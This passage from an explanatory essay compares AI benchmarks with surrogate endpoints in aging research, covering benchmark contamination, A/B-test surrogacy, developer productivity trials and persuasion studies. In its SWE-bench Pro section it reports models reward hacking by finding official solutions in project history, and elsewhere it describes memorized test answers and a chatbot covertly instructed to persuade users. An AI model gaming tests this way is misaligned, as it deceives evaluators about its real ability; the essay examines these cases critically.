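| GPT-4 | 71% | 28% | 29% |
| JSL MedLlama | 61% | 37% | 49% |
| Chimera Llama | 60% | 45% | 48% |
| Biomerge | 57% | 36% | 49% |
| Llama 3 | 54% | 48% | 56% |
| Orpomed | 49% | 24% | 38% |

A correct exam answer raised the chance of a correct decision on the real case by between 1 percentage point (GPT-4) and 14 (Orpomed). Alaa and colleagues call this little improvement, which seems fair for GPT-4 and a bit harsh for Orpomed. The rankings are more damaging, since Llama 3 came second to last on the exam but first on the real cases. Alaa and colleagues report a modest correlation between the two scores, but the correlation calculated from their seven pairs of figures is −0.06, which is effectively zero. Leaving out GPT-4, which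 often declined to answer on the hospital notes, raises it to only 0.18. Seven models are too few to estimate the correlation precisely, but MedQA scores would not have helped a hospital choose among these seven.

The design has weaknesses. The exam offered answer choices and the hospital notes did not, which probably explains much of the general drop in accuracy, since every model did worse on the exam itself as the number of choices grew. Two cases with the same diagnosis may also have little else in common. All of these models are now old. A stronger model would presumably do better on the hospital notes, but that wouldn't show whether a hospital could use MedQA scores to decide which model to buy.

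Alaa and colleagues also checked content validity by counting medical concepts. The exam emphasized diagnosis over treatment, and its case descriptions contained far fewer concepts than real doctors' notes because exam writers leave out whatever the student doesn't need. Real notes are full of irrelevant detail, which tends to distract language models.

Researchers can also probe construct validity by removing what a question supposedly tests. *The Illusion of Readiness* (Gu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) did this with medical questions that come with scans or photographs. On a set from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, GPT-5 scored 81 percent with the images and 68 percent without them. The researchers then selected 175 questions that clinicians agreed nobody could answer without the picture. GPT-5 scored 66 percent on these with the picture and 38 percent without it, so the images helped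 a good deal, but even without them it beat the 20 percent expected from guessing. Its score without pictures fell to 20 percent only when the researchers replaced all the wrong options with irrelevant ones from other questions, so the model had apparently been using the combination of options as a clue. Exam candidates can do this too, but it is a different skill from reading a scan.

More realistic questions would close only part of the gap between benchmark scores and performance in practice. *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (Raman, Cortes-Gomez et al., 2026) reanalyzed a trial with real users and estimated that better test conversations could explain about half of that gap. The rest depended on what people did with the advice.

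### Trial-level surrogacy for an AI product

Suppose an online shop uses an AI agent to answer customers' questions, and its engineers rewrite the agent's instructions. They can test the new version on an in-house benchmark in an afternoon, or they can run an A/B test, which randomly assigns customers to the new or old version and compares outcomes over the following weeks. Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, asks when the benchmark result is good enough to skip the A/B test. An A/B test is a randomized trial, so the R² used for drug trials applies here too.

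Schultzberg, who works at Spotify, separates four things that people may mean when they call a benchmark valid.

| Level | What someone compares | In the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Output | Grades for single answers, with human grades | Does the automatic grader agree with staff about which replies were correct? |
| Cross-system | Rankings of different models | Do models that score higher also please people more? |
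| Unit | Score and outcome for the same user | Does the score account for the agent's whole effect on each customer? |
| Trial | Effects of many changes, on the score and on users | When a change raises the score, do more customers get their problem solved? |

Developers usually check the first two. The third is Prentice's condition, which nobody can check for most benchmarks because they grade answers to stored questions that aren't tied to real customers. The decision to release a change depends on the fourth.

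To estimate the trial-level relationship, the shop would go through its records of past changes and, for each, compare the effect on the benchmark with the effect on customers. But both numbers contain random error, since the benchmark has a limited number of questions and the A/B test a limited number of customers. The error adds scatter, which makes the relationship look weaker than it is. Schultzberg shows that

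observed R² = κ_S × κ_Y × true R²

where κ_S is the share of the variation in benchmark effects that is real and not measurement error, and κ_Y is the same share for the effects on customers. In the paper's worked example, the true benchmark effects have a variance of 4 and error adds 1, so κ_S is 4 ÷ 5 = 0.8. The true effects on customers have a variance of 0.09 and error adds as much again, so κ_Y is 0.5. If the true R² is 0.6, the records will show

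0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.24

and the shop may throw away a fairly good benchmark. The remedy is to estimate the error variances, which any competent A/B test reports, and subtract them before calculating R². In simulations with 200 past changes this removed most of the bias, although the estimates remained rough when the data were very noisy.

A larger sample reduces random error, but it can't fix a biased grader. Many benchmarks now use a second AI model as a judge, because human grading is slow. Say the old version of the shop's agent answers 63 percent of questions well and the new one 65 percent, a real gain of 2 points. The judge passes 90 percent of the old version's good answers and mistakenly passes 5 percent of its bad ones. It is slightly harsher on the new version, perhaps because the style is unfamiliar, and passes only 87 percent of the good answers. The scores are then

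old version: 0.63 × 0.90 + 0.37 × 0.05 = 58.55 percent

new version: 0.65 × 0.87 + 0.35 × 0.05 = 58.30 percent

and a gain of 2 points has become a loss of 0.25. Adding more questions would only make the shop more certain of the wrong answer. If the judge were equally accurate on both versions, the gain would merely shrink to 1.7 points. The same arithmetic works in the other direction. A judge that passed 93 percent of the new version's good answers would report a gain of 3.65 points, nearly twice the real one. This could easily happen, since AI judges are known to prefer their own output. People can catch the problem by grading a sample of answers from both versions.

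Once the shop has a reliable estimate of the relationship, it can calculate how large a benchmark gain must be for harm to customers to be unlikely. Clock researchers have no such threshold. In Schultzberg's example, with a true R² of 0.6 and a 10 percent limit on the risk of releasing a change that doesn't help, the threshold is 2.94 points. Using the benchmark alone, the shop could release 14 percent of changes and reject 6 percent, but it would still have to run an A/B test on the other 80 percent. With a stricter limit of 5 percent, the threshold is 2.35 points if R² is 0.9 and 6.28 points if it is 0.3.

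The shop also has to keep A/B testing some of the changes with the highest scores, because only those tests can show whether high-scoring changes still help customers. In colorectal cancer, a marker's R² fell by about half as treatment improved, and researchers noticed because they kept running trials. Schultzberg recommends A/B testing a random share of the high-scoring changes.

The method has had one public test, on old data from Upworthy, a website that tested competing headlines for its articles on real visitors. After exclusions, 183 pairs of headlines remained. An AI judge rated every headline from 0 to 100 five times, and Schultzberg compared the difference in ratings with the difference in clicks. Both measurements were fairly precise (κ_S was 0.93 and κ_Y 0.74), so noise could not have obscured the relationship between them much. The corrected R² was 0.023, about the same as for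 the disappearance of breast tumors. By the formula, skipping the A/B test would have been safe only if one headline's rating led the other's by at least 134 points, which is impossible on a 100-point scale.

The judge rated how clearly each headline told readers what they would get, but the outcome was clicks, and a headline can attract clicks by holding something back. A judge asked to predict clicks might have done much better. The Upworthy data therefore show that a precise score can be useless as a surrogate, and that the method will detect this, but not that benchmarks in general are useless. Showing that would take records of many product changes from many companies, which should be much easier to assemble than the equivalent for aging, since an A/B test takes weeks and companies run them all the time.

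### Leaked answers and faulty questions

A benchmark that starts out as a good stand-in for useful ability can also become a poor one. Test questions or answers can end up in a model's training data, which is called contamination, or the test items can turn out to be faulty. Both happened to SWE-bench Verified, which was the standard test of AI programming for a year and a half.

Each task in SWE-bench Verified is a real problem that somebody reported in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the report and the code as it stood at the time and has to write a fix, which hidden tests check. To build the benchmark in 2024, OpenAI had three engineers review each of 1,699 tasks from an older one and kept 500. On February 23, 2026, the company announced that it would stop reporting the scores. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026)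 gives the reasons.

Its engineers had audited 138 tasks that one of the company's models could not reliably solve in 64 attempts. At least 59.4 percent of them, or about 82 tasks, were defective. Some had hidden tests that required details the problem report never mentioned, such as a particular function name, while others tested for extra features the report didn't ask for. The defective tasks made up 16 percent of the whole benchmark, so even a perfect programmer without inside knowledge would probably have scored about 84 percent, compared with the 80.9 percent the best models had reached.

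A test that rejects good work understates a model's ability, but it can overstate the ability of a model that has seen the answer. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`. The problem report did not mention it, but the model's written reasoning included the fact that it had appeared in version 4.1 of the software. Those 31 tasks are worth 6.2 points on this benchmark, where the best published score had risen by 6 points in the previous six months.

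OpenAI then used one model to elicit memorized answers from three others, made by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and all three produced some. Google's Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of a task and its official solution after seeing only the task's ID number. This shows that the models' training included some of the tasks, but not how much this raised their scores. OpenAI concluded that higher scores increasingly reflected exposure to the test. The research group Epoch AI still lists the benchmark but labels it "Flawed" (Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*).

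OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder set with 731 public tasks, as the replacement. The company withdrew the recommendation four and a half months later, on July 8, 2026, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*. Scores had climbed from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes a new audit that estimated about 30 percent of the tasks were broken. An automated review supervised by researchers found 200 broken tasks, and a panel of engineers found 249.

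If 249 of the 731 tasks are broken, a model that solved every sound task would score 65.9 percent, so at least about 14 of the 80.3 points must have come from broken tasks. With the lower count, the minimum is about 8. Some of these passes may reflect real skill, because a model that guesses well can still solve a vague task. Others may not, because one common fault was a test so lax that an incomplete fix could pass. Some models also looked up the official solution in the project's record of past changes. This is a form of reward hacking, which means getting a passing score through a flaw in the test. The Decoder reports that Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, had already dropped the benchmark because of reward hacking.

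OpenAI has not named a successor. It asked for new benchmarks written from scratch by experienced programmers, which would be harder to leak and easier to grade fairly. The company deserves some credit for publishing the faults in a test it had built and then in the one it had endorsed. Because of those faults, nobody could say how much of a gain of a few points on either test came from better programming, though this doesn't mean that the models can't program.

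### Forty-five times the code

Some striking recent figures about AI's usefulness come from Anthropic's share-offering filings rather than a benchmark. Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude wrote over 90 percent of the company's code contributions in September 2026, and that each engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024, as reported in 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026). The company added that it was close to a threshold of drastically faster progress, according to Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026). Within days, the Brazilian technology site TecStudio presented the increase in code as a 45-fold increase in productivity in its headline, *Claude já escreve 90% do código da Anthropic com produtividade 45x maior* (2026).

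Anthropic uses code to build better models, so the amount of code is a marker, although one taken from real work. On the ladder of claims, it sits just below the top rung for AI, which requires that people get more or better work done. The amount of code can rise without the outcome improving. Claude may write longer programs than a person would for the same job, or write tools that engineers use once and discard. Faster coding also doesn't shorten a training run that takes weeks.

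METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examined Anthropic's research from the inside and found that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). This estimate of the outcome is much smaller than the 45-fold figure for code. The two figures cover different periods, but even if the pace had also doubled the year before, the total increase would be about fourfold. Doubling the speed of AI research in a year is still a very large effect, and arguably more important than the headline figure.

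The estimate has its own problem. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic believed in August that AI had significantly sped up its research but had not yet doubled its speed.

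A second figure is the share of research and development that AI performs, one of three measures that Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced and that the company plans to keep publishing. In August 2026, Claude led 26 percent of the work, up from 1 percent in March, and took part in over 90 percent, but did none of it fully autonomously (KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*). The scale for AI's level of involvement comes from Epoch AI, which has also published a list of more than sixty research tasks, each rated from 0 to 5 for how far AI automates it. Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings behind the 26 percent.

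This evidence is weaker than the code figure and belongs nearer the benchmark rung, because AI judges assigned the grades. Schultzberg's warning is quite relevant here. If the judges became more generous between March and August, or if they overrate work by models like themselves, part of the rise is an artifact, though only a very large bias could produce all of it. Even a perfectly accurate 26 percent would measure how people and Claude divide the work, not how much more work gets done.

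The figure for the share of research could move up the ladder if people outside the company graded a sample of projects from March and August, without knowing which month each came from, and compared their grades with the models'. Anthropic plans to bring in outside evaluators to monitor its measures, which could make this possible. Surveying staff instead would not be an easy fix. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D"*, which examined an earlier Anthropic report, cites research showing how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers from such surveys.

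For code, Anthropic could choose some projects at random, have engineers do them without Claude, and compare how long the projects take and how good the results are. This would slow down a company in a race, but a few dozen small projects would give better evidence than any count of lines of code. Anthropic could more easily check whether the teams whose code output grew most also finished the most research. It has run at least one test with a human baseline, which compared Claude's choice of the next step with the researcher's own at difficult moments in real research sessions. Claude's choice held up 51 percent of the time in November 2025 and 64 percent in April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. The test measures judgment rather than the volume of code, but it doesn't measure finished research.

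### When many benchmarks rise together

Defenders of benchmarks have a good reply to much of this criticism. Any single test may be badly made or have leaked into training data, but new models tend to improve on hundreds of independently written tests at once, in subjects from law to physics. The simplest explanation is that the models have become more capable. Salaudeen and colleagues, who criticize most claims based on benchmarks, accept a version of this argument. They write that when a new training method raises scores on several tests, it tends to help on new tasks too.

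Epoch AI has turned the idea into a single number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. A reference page titled *Epoch AI* explains that the index relies on item response theory, which education researchers developed to compare students who sat different exams. In its common form, the chance of success is

P = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the ability of the model, b is the difficulty of the test, and a is how sharply the test separates strong models from weak ones. A computer finds the values that best fit all the scores together. A model that has memorized one benchmark will do better there than its other results predict, and this has little effect on its θ. Epoch also keeps adding tests. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) announced 13 in July, after nine the month before, and models have had less chance to train on new tests.

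Agreement among aging clocks meant less than it seemed to, because the clocks use many of the same DNA sites. Benchmarks have less in common, but they do share features such as the multiple-choice format and developers who watch the scores, so the common factor is probably ability mixed with some test-taking skill. The gains remain when researchers try to remove that skill. When Gu and colleagues removed the shortcuts in their medical questions, newer models still beat older ones, by modest amounts. There is also evidence from outside the tests. In June 2026, after Anthropic had announced a model that could find software security holes by itself, 21 large organizations disclosed around 1,500 serious ones, which Epoch AI puts at more than 3.5 times the previous monthly record. The increase may simply be due to people searching harder, though they were using AI to search.

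So the reply is right about large differences. A model that is far ahead on a broad index is very likely to be more useful for most purposes. But this doesn't show that small differences mean anything, because of a statistical trap that Schultzberg describes. Score and usefulness could be unrelated among old models and also among new ones, while the new models are better on both. Pooling the two groups would then produce a strong correlation, entirely because of the gap between them. In Schultzberg's example, two classes of product changes each have an R² of zero, but the pooled R² is 0.81. Most of the evidence that benchmarks track ability comes from pooling models across years of rapid progress. But people mostly use benchmarks to decide between current models a few points apart, and the pooled correlation doesn't show whether such small gaps reflect a difference in usefulness.

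## From mice to people and from test tasks to real work

A study of mouse lifespan does not need a surrogate endpoint, because it measures length of life directly, but its results may not hold in people. External validity is the degree to which a result holds outside the setting in which researchers found it. For aging drugs, the other setting is usually another species. AI benchmarks have a similar limitation. Even if a benchmark measures programming ability well, a system that scores highly on it may do badly in an office where the instructions are vague, the files are disorganized and a colleague has to approve the result.

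A model organism is a species that biologists study in place of another, usually because it is cheaper to keep and has a shorter lifespan. The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* lives for about three weeks, a fruit fly for two or three months and a laboratory mouse for two or three years. All of them share much of their cell machinery with people, including mTOR, the protein that rapamycin blocks. Worms have no heart or lungs, which hardly matters for studying how that protein works. But it is a serious limitation when predicting how much longer a drug will make people live, because people often die of heart or lung disease.

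### What happened in 667 animal studies

The broadest check on this evidence is *Reporting quality, effect sizes, and biases for aging interventions* (Parish, Ioannidis and colleagues, 2025), which analyzes 667 studies published from 1948 to 2024. The studies come from DrugAge, a database of experiments on drugs and animal lifespan. Treated animals outlived the controls in 89 percent of the 720 experiments examined, and the median gain was 13.3 percent.

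Few of the studies describe basic precautions. Only 19.9 percent mention randomization, and 3.0 percent mention that the person recording the outcome did not know which animals had received the drug. That second precaution matters because researchers often decide whether a worm is dead by prodding it and watching for movement, and someone who hopes the drug works may give a treated worm an extra prod. Mouse studies mention randomization more often than worm studies do (58.8 percent against 5.1 percent), but there was no clear improvement over the decades. Parish and colleagues concede that some teams may have randomized their animals without saying so.

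There were also signs of bias towards positive results. Smaller studies tended to report larger effects, which would happen if small studies with disappointing results often went unpublished. Parish and colleagues also expected 499 experiments to reach ordinary statistical significance, but 546 did. The pattern in the small studies could have another explanation, because the analysis pooled dozens of species, which may differ both in how many animals a laboratory uses and in how strongly they respond to drugs. The tests also can't identify which results are wrong.

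Scientists had tested 35 of the compounds in both mammals and non-mammals. Twenty-one lengthened life in non-mammals, and seven of those also did so in mammals. (The paper's discussion gives eight, but its results name seven.) Two others, the plant compound quercetin and a food preservative, shortened mammals' lives.

Whether one in three is a poor success rate depends on the rate among compounds that had failed in non-mammals. Parish and colleagues don't report that rate, but it follows from their figures, since ten compounds in all lengthened life in mammals.

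| Result in non-mammals | Compounds | Also lengthened life in mammals | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lengthened life | 21 | 7 | 33% |
| No significant gain | 14 | 3 | 21% |

So success in a worm or fly raised the chance of success in a mammal from 21 to 33 percent, and with so few compounds the difference could easily be luck. A laboratory using this table's first column as a filter would have rejected rapamycin, one of the three compounds in the bottom row. Rapamycin has by far the most evidence in mammals, from 2,761 animals, while no other successful compound had more than 370.

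The sizes of the gains don't match well either. The median gain was 17.5 percent in non-mammals and 7.4 percent in mammals, and the correlation between gains in the two groups was 0.25. The non-mammal results therefore account for roughly 6 percent of the variation in mammals, which is close to the R² of the worst surrogates in medicine. The true figure may well be higher, because most of the mammal experiments were small and random error weakens an observed relationship, as it does when a company compares benchmark gains with customer outcomes.

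The timing of treatment also makes the results harder to apply to people. Half of the experiments started treatment before the animal had lived 5.7 percent of its species' typical lifespan, equivalent to before age five in a person who lives to 80. In mammals the median was 26.2 percent, or about age 21 in human terms. Only 58 of the 720 experiments began at the halfway point or later, although middle-aged and older people are the most likely to want such a drug. Early and late treatment had similar effects on average, but Parish and colleagues warn that there were too few late starts to be sure.

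They also call the comparison between species exploratory. They took numbers from only 21 percent of the experiments in DrugAge, and the database may leave out compounds that never looked promising. Still, anyone who argues that results in worms apply to people now has to explain why they should carry over to people more easily than to mice.

### Longer life without slower aging

Mice can also live longer for reasons that would not help people much. In *Every-other-day feeding extends lifespan but fails to delay many symptoms of aging*, Xie, Neff and colleagues (2017) gave male mice food only on alternate days. These mice lived 908 days on average, 13 percent longer than the 806 days for mice that ate whenever they liked. Most mice in both groups died of cancer, especially cancers of the blood, and the fasting mice had fewer tumors when they died.

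Xie and colleagues measured 239 traits to test whether the mice on the diet had aged more slowly. Of these traits, 116 changed with age, and the diet improved 40 of those. But the researchers had also put some young mice on the diet for just one month. In these mice, which had barely had time to age, 33 of the 40 traits shifted in much the same way. That left seven traits on which the diet appeared to slow aging, while 14 got worse. The researchers concluded that a delay in fatal cancers was enough to explain the longer lives.

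Cancer is itself a disease of old age, so delaying it is a sort of success. The delay adds a lot to the average lifespan in a strain of mouse that nearly always dies of cancer, but it would add less in people, who die of a wider range of causes, with heart disease at the top. The study covered one sex of one inbred strain, and other treatments may work differently, but a gain in lifespan alone doesn't show whether a treatment works by delaying cancer or in some other way.

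### The two monkey trials

Rhesus monkeys are much closer relatives of ours than mice and typically live about 26 years in captivity. In the late 1980s two American teams, at the University of Wisconsin and the National Institute on Aging, began feeding some monkeys about 30 percent less than the controls. The CALERIE trial used the same basic treatment, but the monkey researchers could follow their animals until they died.

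*Caloric Restriction Delays Disease Onset and Mortality in Rhesus Monkeys* (Colman, Anderson and colleagues, 2009) reported that in the Wisconsin trial of 76 monkeys, 37 percent of the controls had died of age-related causes, compared with 13 percent of those on the diet. The count left out deaths that the team judged unrelated to aging, such as deaths under anesthesia. When the team included every death, the difference was not statistically significant until a later report. *Impact of caloric restriction on health and survival in rhesus monkeys from the NIA study* (Mattison, Roth and colleagues, 2012) then found no gain in survival at the National Institute on Aging, whether the monkeys started the diet young or old.

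The food is the most likely explanation. Wisconsin's controls could eat as much as they wanted of a purified diet that was 28.5 percent sugar. The institute's controls ate food made from natural ingredients, with 3.9 percent sugar, in portions measured to keep them from getting fat. So Wisconsin compared a restricted diet with something like overeating, while the institute compared it with an already moderate one. In a joint 2017 analysis, *Caloric restriction improves health and survival of rhesus monkeys*, the two teams found that the institute's controls had weighed less than Wisconsin's and concluded that restriction does help.

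This account is plausible, but the teams arrived at it after seeing the results, and the trials also differed in the monkeys' ages and ancestry. No one has run a trial that would separate these factors. If the account is right, the claim that eating 30 percent less lengthens life is incomplete without a stated comparison diet. A person who eats large portions and has many soft drinks might expect something like the Wisconsin result, while a slim person with a sensible diet might expect something closer to the other trial's result.

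### Taurine

Taurine, an amino acid added to energy drinks, is one of the seven compounds that lengthened life in both groups of animals. *Taurine deficiency as a driver of aging* (Singh, Gollapalli and colleagues, 2023) made it famous. Middle-aged mice given taurine daily lived 10 to 12 percent longer than controls, and monkeys given it for six months improved on several measures of health. Blood levels of taurine were also lower in older mice, monkeys and humans, and a 60-year-old had only about a third as much as a five-year-old. If people run short of taurine as they age, they might benefit from replacing it.

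Two years later, Fernandez, Bernier and colleagues (2025) tested the premise in *Is taurine an aging biomarker?* They measured taurine in three groups of people from different places, and in monkeys and mice, sampling the same individuals repeatedly. Levels generally rose with age or stayed the same. They also tended to differ more between people than they changed within any one person, so a single low reading is weak evidence of how a person is aging.

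The 2025 finding by Fernandez and colleagues removed the main reason for expecting the mouse result to carry over to people. They did not test whether taurine supplements work, and the mice given taurine still lived longer. A drug can also help people who have no shortage of it, as aspirin does. But taurine is again one of many compounds that have worked in mice, and only a human trial could show whether it works in people.

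### Programmers with and without AI

AI research also has a sound result from one setting that people applied to others. In early 2025 METR ran a randomized trial with 16 experienced programmers, described in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). The programmers listed 246 real tasks from large open-source projects they had worked on for years, and METR randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI. They expected AI to save them 24 percent of their time and afterwards believed it had saved them 20 percent, but the tasks took 19 percent longer with AI, with an uncertainty range of 2 to 39 percent.

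The trial had a control condition and measured real work, which put it well ahead of most evidence at the time. But it studied developers who knew their code extremely well and used the tools of early 2025. A beginner on an unfamiliar project could have had a quite different experience. One of the 16 developers warned in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts* that it would be a mistake to still cite the result three months later. That developer had also kept some tasks out of the trial, including ones that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI and large, open-ended ones on which AI might have helped more.

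This habit spoiled the follow-up. From August 2025, METR repeated the experiment with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. In February METR (2026) reported that the ten returning programmers were now 18 percent faster with AI and the new recruits 4 percent faster. Both uncertainty ranges included no effect at all. But between 30 and 50 percent of the programmers said they had kept some tasks out of the study because they didn't want to do them without AI, and others refused to take part. (The pay had also dropped from $150 to $50 an hour.)

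Suppose a programmer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI, and AI halves the time on four of them and makes no difference to the other six. If all ten go into the trial, the results will show that AI cuts the total from 100 hours to 80. If the programmer holds back the four that AI speeds up, the results will show no effect, however carefully the researchers randomize the other six.

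METR concluded that its figures were probably too low and were very weak evidence about the real size of the speedup. Some people also ran several AI agents at once and couldn't say how long any one task had taken, and one programmer finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), an outside analysis, tried to fill in the missing programmers and tasks. Using assumptions chosen to favor AI, it estimated a speedup of about 20 percent, compared with roughly 6 percent in the raw data. The exercise is useful, but the missing values are still guesses.

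### What is known about AI at work now

All of those figures describe tools at least a year old. No large trial has compared using newer tools with working without AI, and recruiting for one may no longer be possible. Researchers have turned to other designs, each with its own drawback.

Surveys are the cheapest way to measure AI's effect on real work. Between February and April, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how much they gained from AI. The median estimate was that AI made them three times as fast, but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the wording of the question. Both can be true, because people use AI to build things they wouldn't otherwise have bothered with, such as an attractive dashboard. But programmers in the 2025 trial misjudged AI's effect on their speed by about 40 percentage points, so it would be unwise to take either number literally.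 METR's own staff, who knew about that result, gave the lowest estimates of any group.

Another approach is to let every participant use AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot published in November, randomly assigned each participant to work with Anthropic's Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours to speed up the same model-training program. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others got in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times. No one could hold back a task, because there was only one. The drawback is that the pilot is close to a benchmark with people added, since it compares two AI models on a single problem with a clear numerical score.

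Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, used records of programming work at 718 firms up to March 2026 to compare firms that adopted AI tools early with firms that adopted them later or never. After firms adopted AI agents, their programmers wrote 30 percent more lines of code. The number of finished pieces of work rose by a small amount that could have been chance, and the data ruled out an increase of more than 12 percent. The extra code piled up at the review stage, where colleagues took longer to check it and sent more of it back. Firms chose when to adopt, so this evidence is weaker than a randomized trial. But it shows how a real gain at one step can mostly disappear before it reaches the customer, and why Anthropic's 45-fold increase in code is hard to interpret.

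The estimate that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before has a similar limit, because much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers and the pace on messier work could be different. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyzes the benchmarks, and that it falls to 1.4 if the analysis includes other companies' models. METR tentatively credits AI assistance with about 80 percent of the current acceleration.

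*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on messier tasks, taken from Epoch AI's own work. None met Epoch AI's standard for an employee, including the two that lead its index of general capabilities. A model that misses that standard can still save an employee hours of work. But leading the index did not show that a model could take over a job, at least at Epoch AI.

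The evidence as a whole makes it very likely that AI now speeds up programming, and by more than it did in 2025. It is still uncertain how much of the speedup leads to more or better software, and this probably varies a good deal with how quickly an organization can check the work.

### One open argument and eight weeks of hints

The gap between tests and ordinary use is unusually easy to see in persuasion research, because one team measured both in the same group of people. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested AI systems against professional canvassers and world championship debaters in almost 19,000 conversations. The AI systems changed more minds, even when the humans had prepared and stood to win £1,000. In a final experiment, AI was nearly three times as effective as professional fundraisers at getting people to give real money to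 charity.

In all of these experiments, people had agreed to sit down and talk. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what would happen if a company quietly told its chatbot to push a view on people who were using it for other things. They built their own chatbot and recruited 3,160 registered voters, who used it for a month before the experiment began. The topic was universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. For eight weeks, the chatbot argued against some participants' position whenever the subject came up naturally. The others used an ordinary version, and at the end some of them had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly tried to change their minds.

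The open conversation moved support for a $1,500 monthly payment by 21 percentage points, while eight weeks of covert argument moved it by 1 point (uncertainty range −1.6 to 3.7). On a finer scale that combined three questions, the effects were 0.36 and 0.034 standard deviations, so the open conversation had about ten times the effect.

The treatments differed as well as the settings, so these results don't establish that AI persuades in the laboratory but not in life. The open chatbot argued at length, with a median of 212 words about basic income. The covert one made its case in a median of 54 words per conversation, as an aside in a discussion of something else. The researchers also measured the effect of the open conversation immediately, while some people in the covert group had last heard an argument weeks before.

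The paper's estimates allow a rough division of the tenfold gap.

| Group | Effect (standard deviations) | Main change from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| One open conversation | 0.36 | |
| Covert arguments, people reached, with an opening in the last 24 hours | 0.14 | Brief asides replace a sustained argument |
| Covert arguments, everyone reached | 0.068 | More time has passed |
| Covert arguments, everyone assigned to them | 0.034 | Many people never heard one |

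Each step down reduces the effect by a factor of 2 to 2.6, for a combined factor of a little over ten. This breakdown is an inference, and the second row is uncertain because people who happened to discuss money the day before the survey may differ from the rest. But it suggests that the rarity of openings, which Velez and colleagues emphasize in their summary, explains only about a factor of two. The effect would still have been small if the chatbot had reached everyone with the same brief asides.

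Another result in the paper supports this. Before the main experiment, the researchers gave the chatbot a similar hidden instruction to speak well of social media and paid people to discuss the topic with it. Opinions moved by 0.168 standard deviations, and the shift was 0.101 three weeks later. So covert persuasion can work fairly well when people spend a whole conversation on the subject.

In some ways the experiment made covert persuasion easier than it would be in practice. Few people have firm views on basic income, and participants were paid to hold at least ten conversations a week. After five weeks only a third of them had encountered an argument, so the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the home page. A company could, however, be more aggressive than this chatbot, though at some risk, since even with these mild hints users rated the chatbot as more biased and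 were less willing to keep using it.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues more broadly that the persuasive power AI shows in studies does not carry over to the world at all. His best evidence comes from a campaign in the 2026 US midterm elections that used a chatbot to text voters, only 1.7 percent of whom replied. He also notes that Republicans paid for about 90 percent of the AI-generated advertising and then did worse than the polls had predicted. The advertising result is weak evidence, because an advertisement is not a conversation and nobody knows how the party would have done without the advertising.

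AI persuasion looks less dramatic once the cost of reaching people is included. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) cites an estimate that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of getting the voter's attention, compared with $100 for traditional methods. That would be a real saving for a campaign, but it is far from the power to control how people vote. There is good support for the claim that AI beats experts in a conversation, but the claim that it can therefore swing an election needs evidence about who would have that conversation.

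### Forecasts scored on real storms

Sometimes an AI system can be tested directly on the work it is used for. Google DeepMind, for example, has an AI model that predicts a hurricane's path and strength. Meteorologists score it by waiting a few days and comparing the forecast with the storm. The answer can't leak into the training data because it doesn't exist yet, and the developer can't choose which storms occur.

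The US National Hurricane Center has used AI models since June 2025. *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (AFP, 2026) reports that DeepMind's three-day forecasts are on average as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts, and that the center ranks DeepMind's model among its best tools. In *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, the meteorologist Michael Lowry (2026) compared the model with the center's official forecasts for the 2026 season up to September 6. The model predicted storms' paths better, by up to 30 percent at five days ahead, and their strength about as well.

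Lowry's comparison stops just before the usual peak of the Atlantic season, so it covers a limited number of storms. Better forecasts save lives only if officials act on them and people leave in time, which these scores don't measure. But concluding from the scores that the model forecasts hurricanes well requires hardly any inference. A longevity researcher would need a finished human trial to draw a conclusion this directly.

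### When to expect a result to carry over

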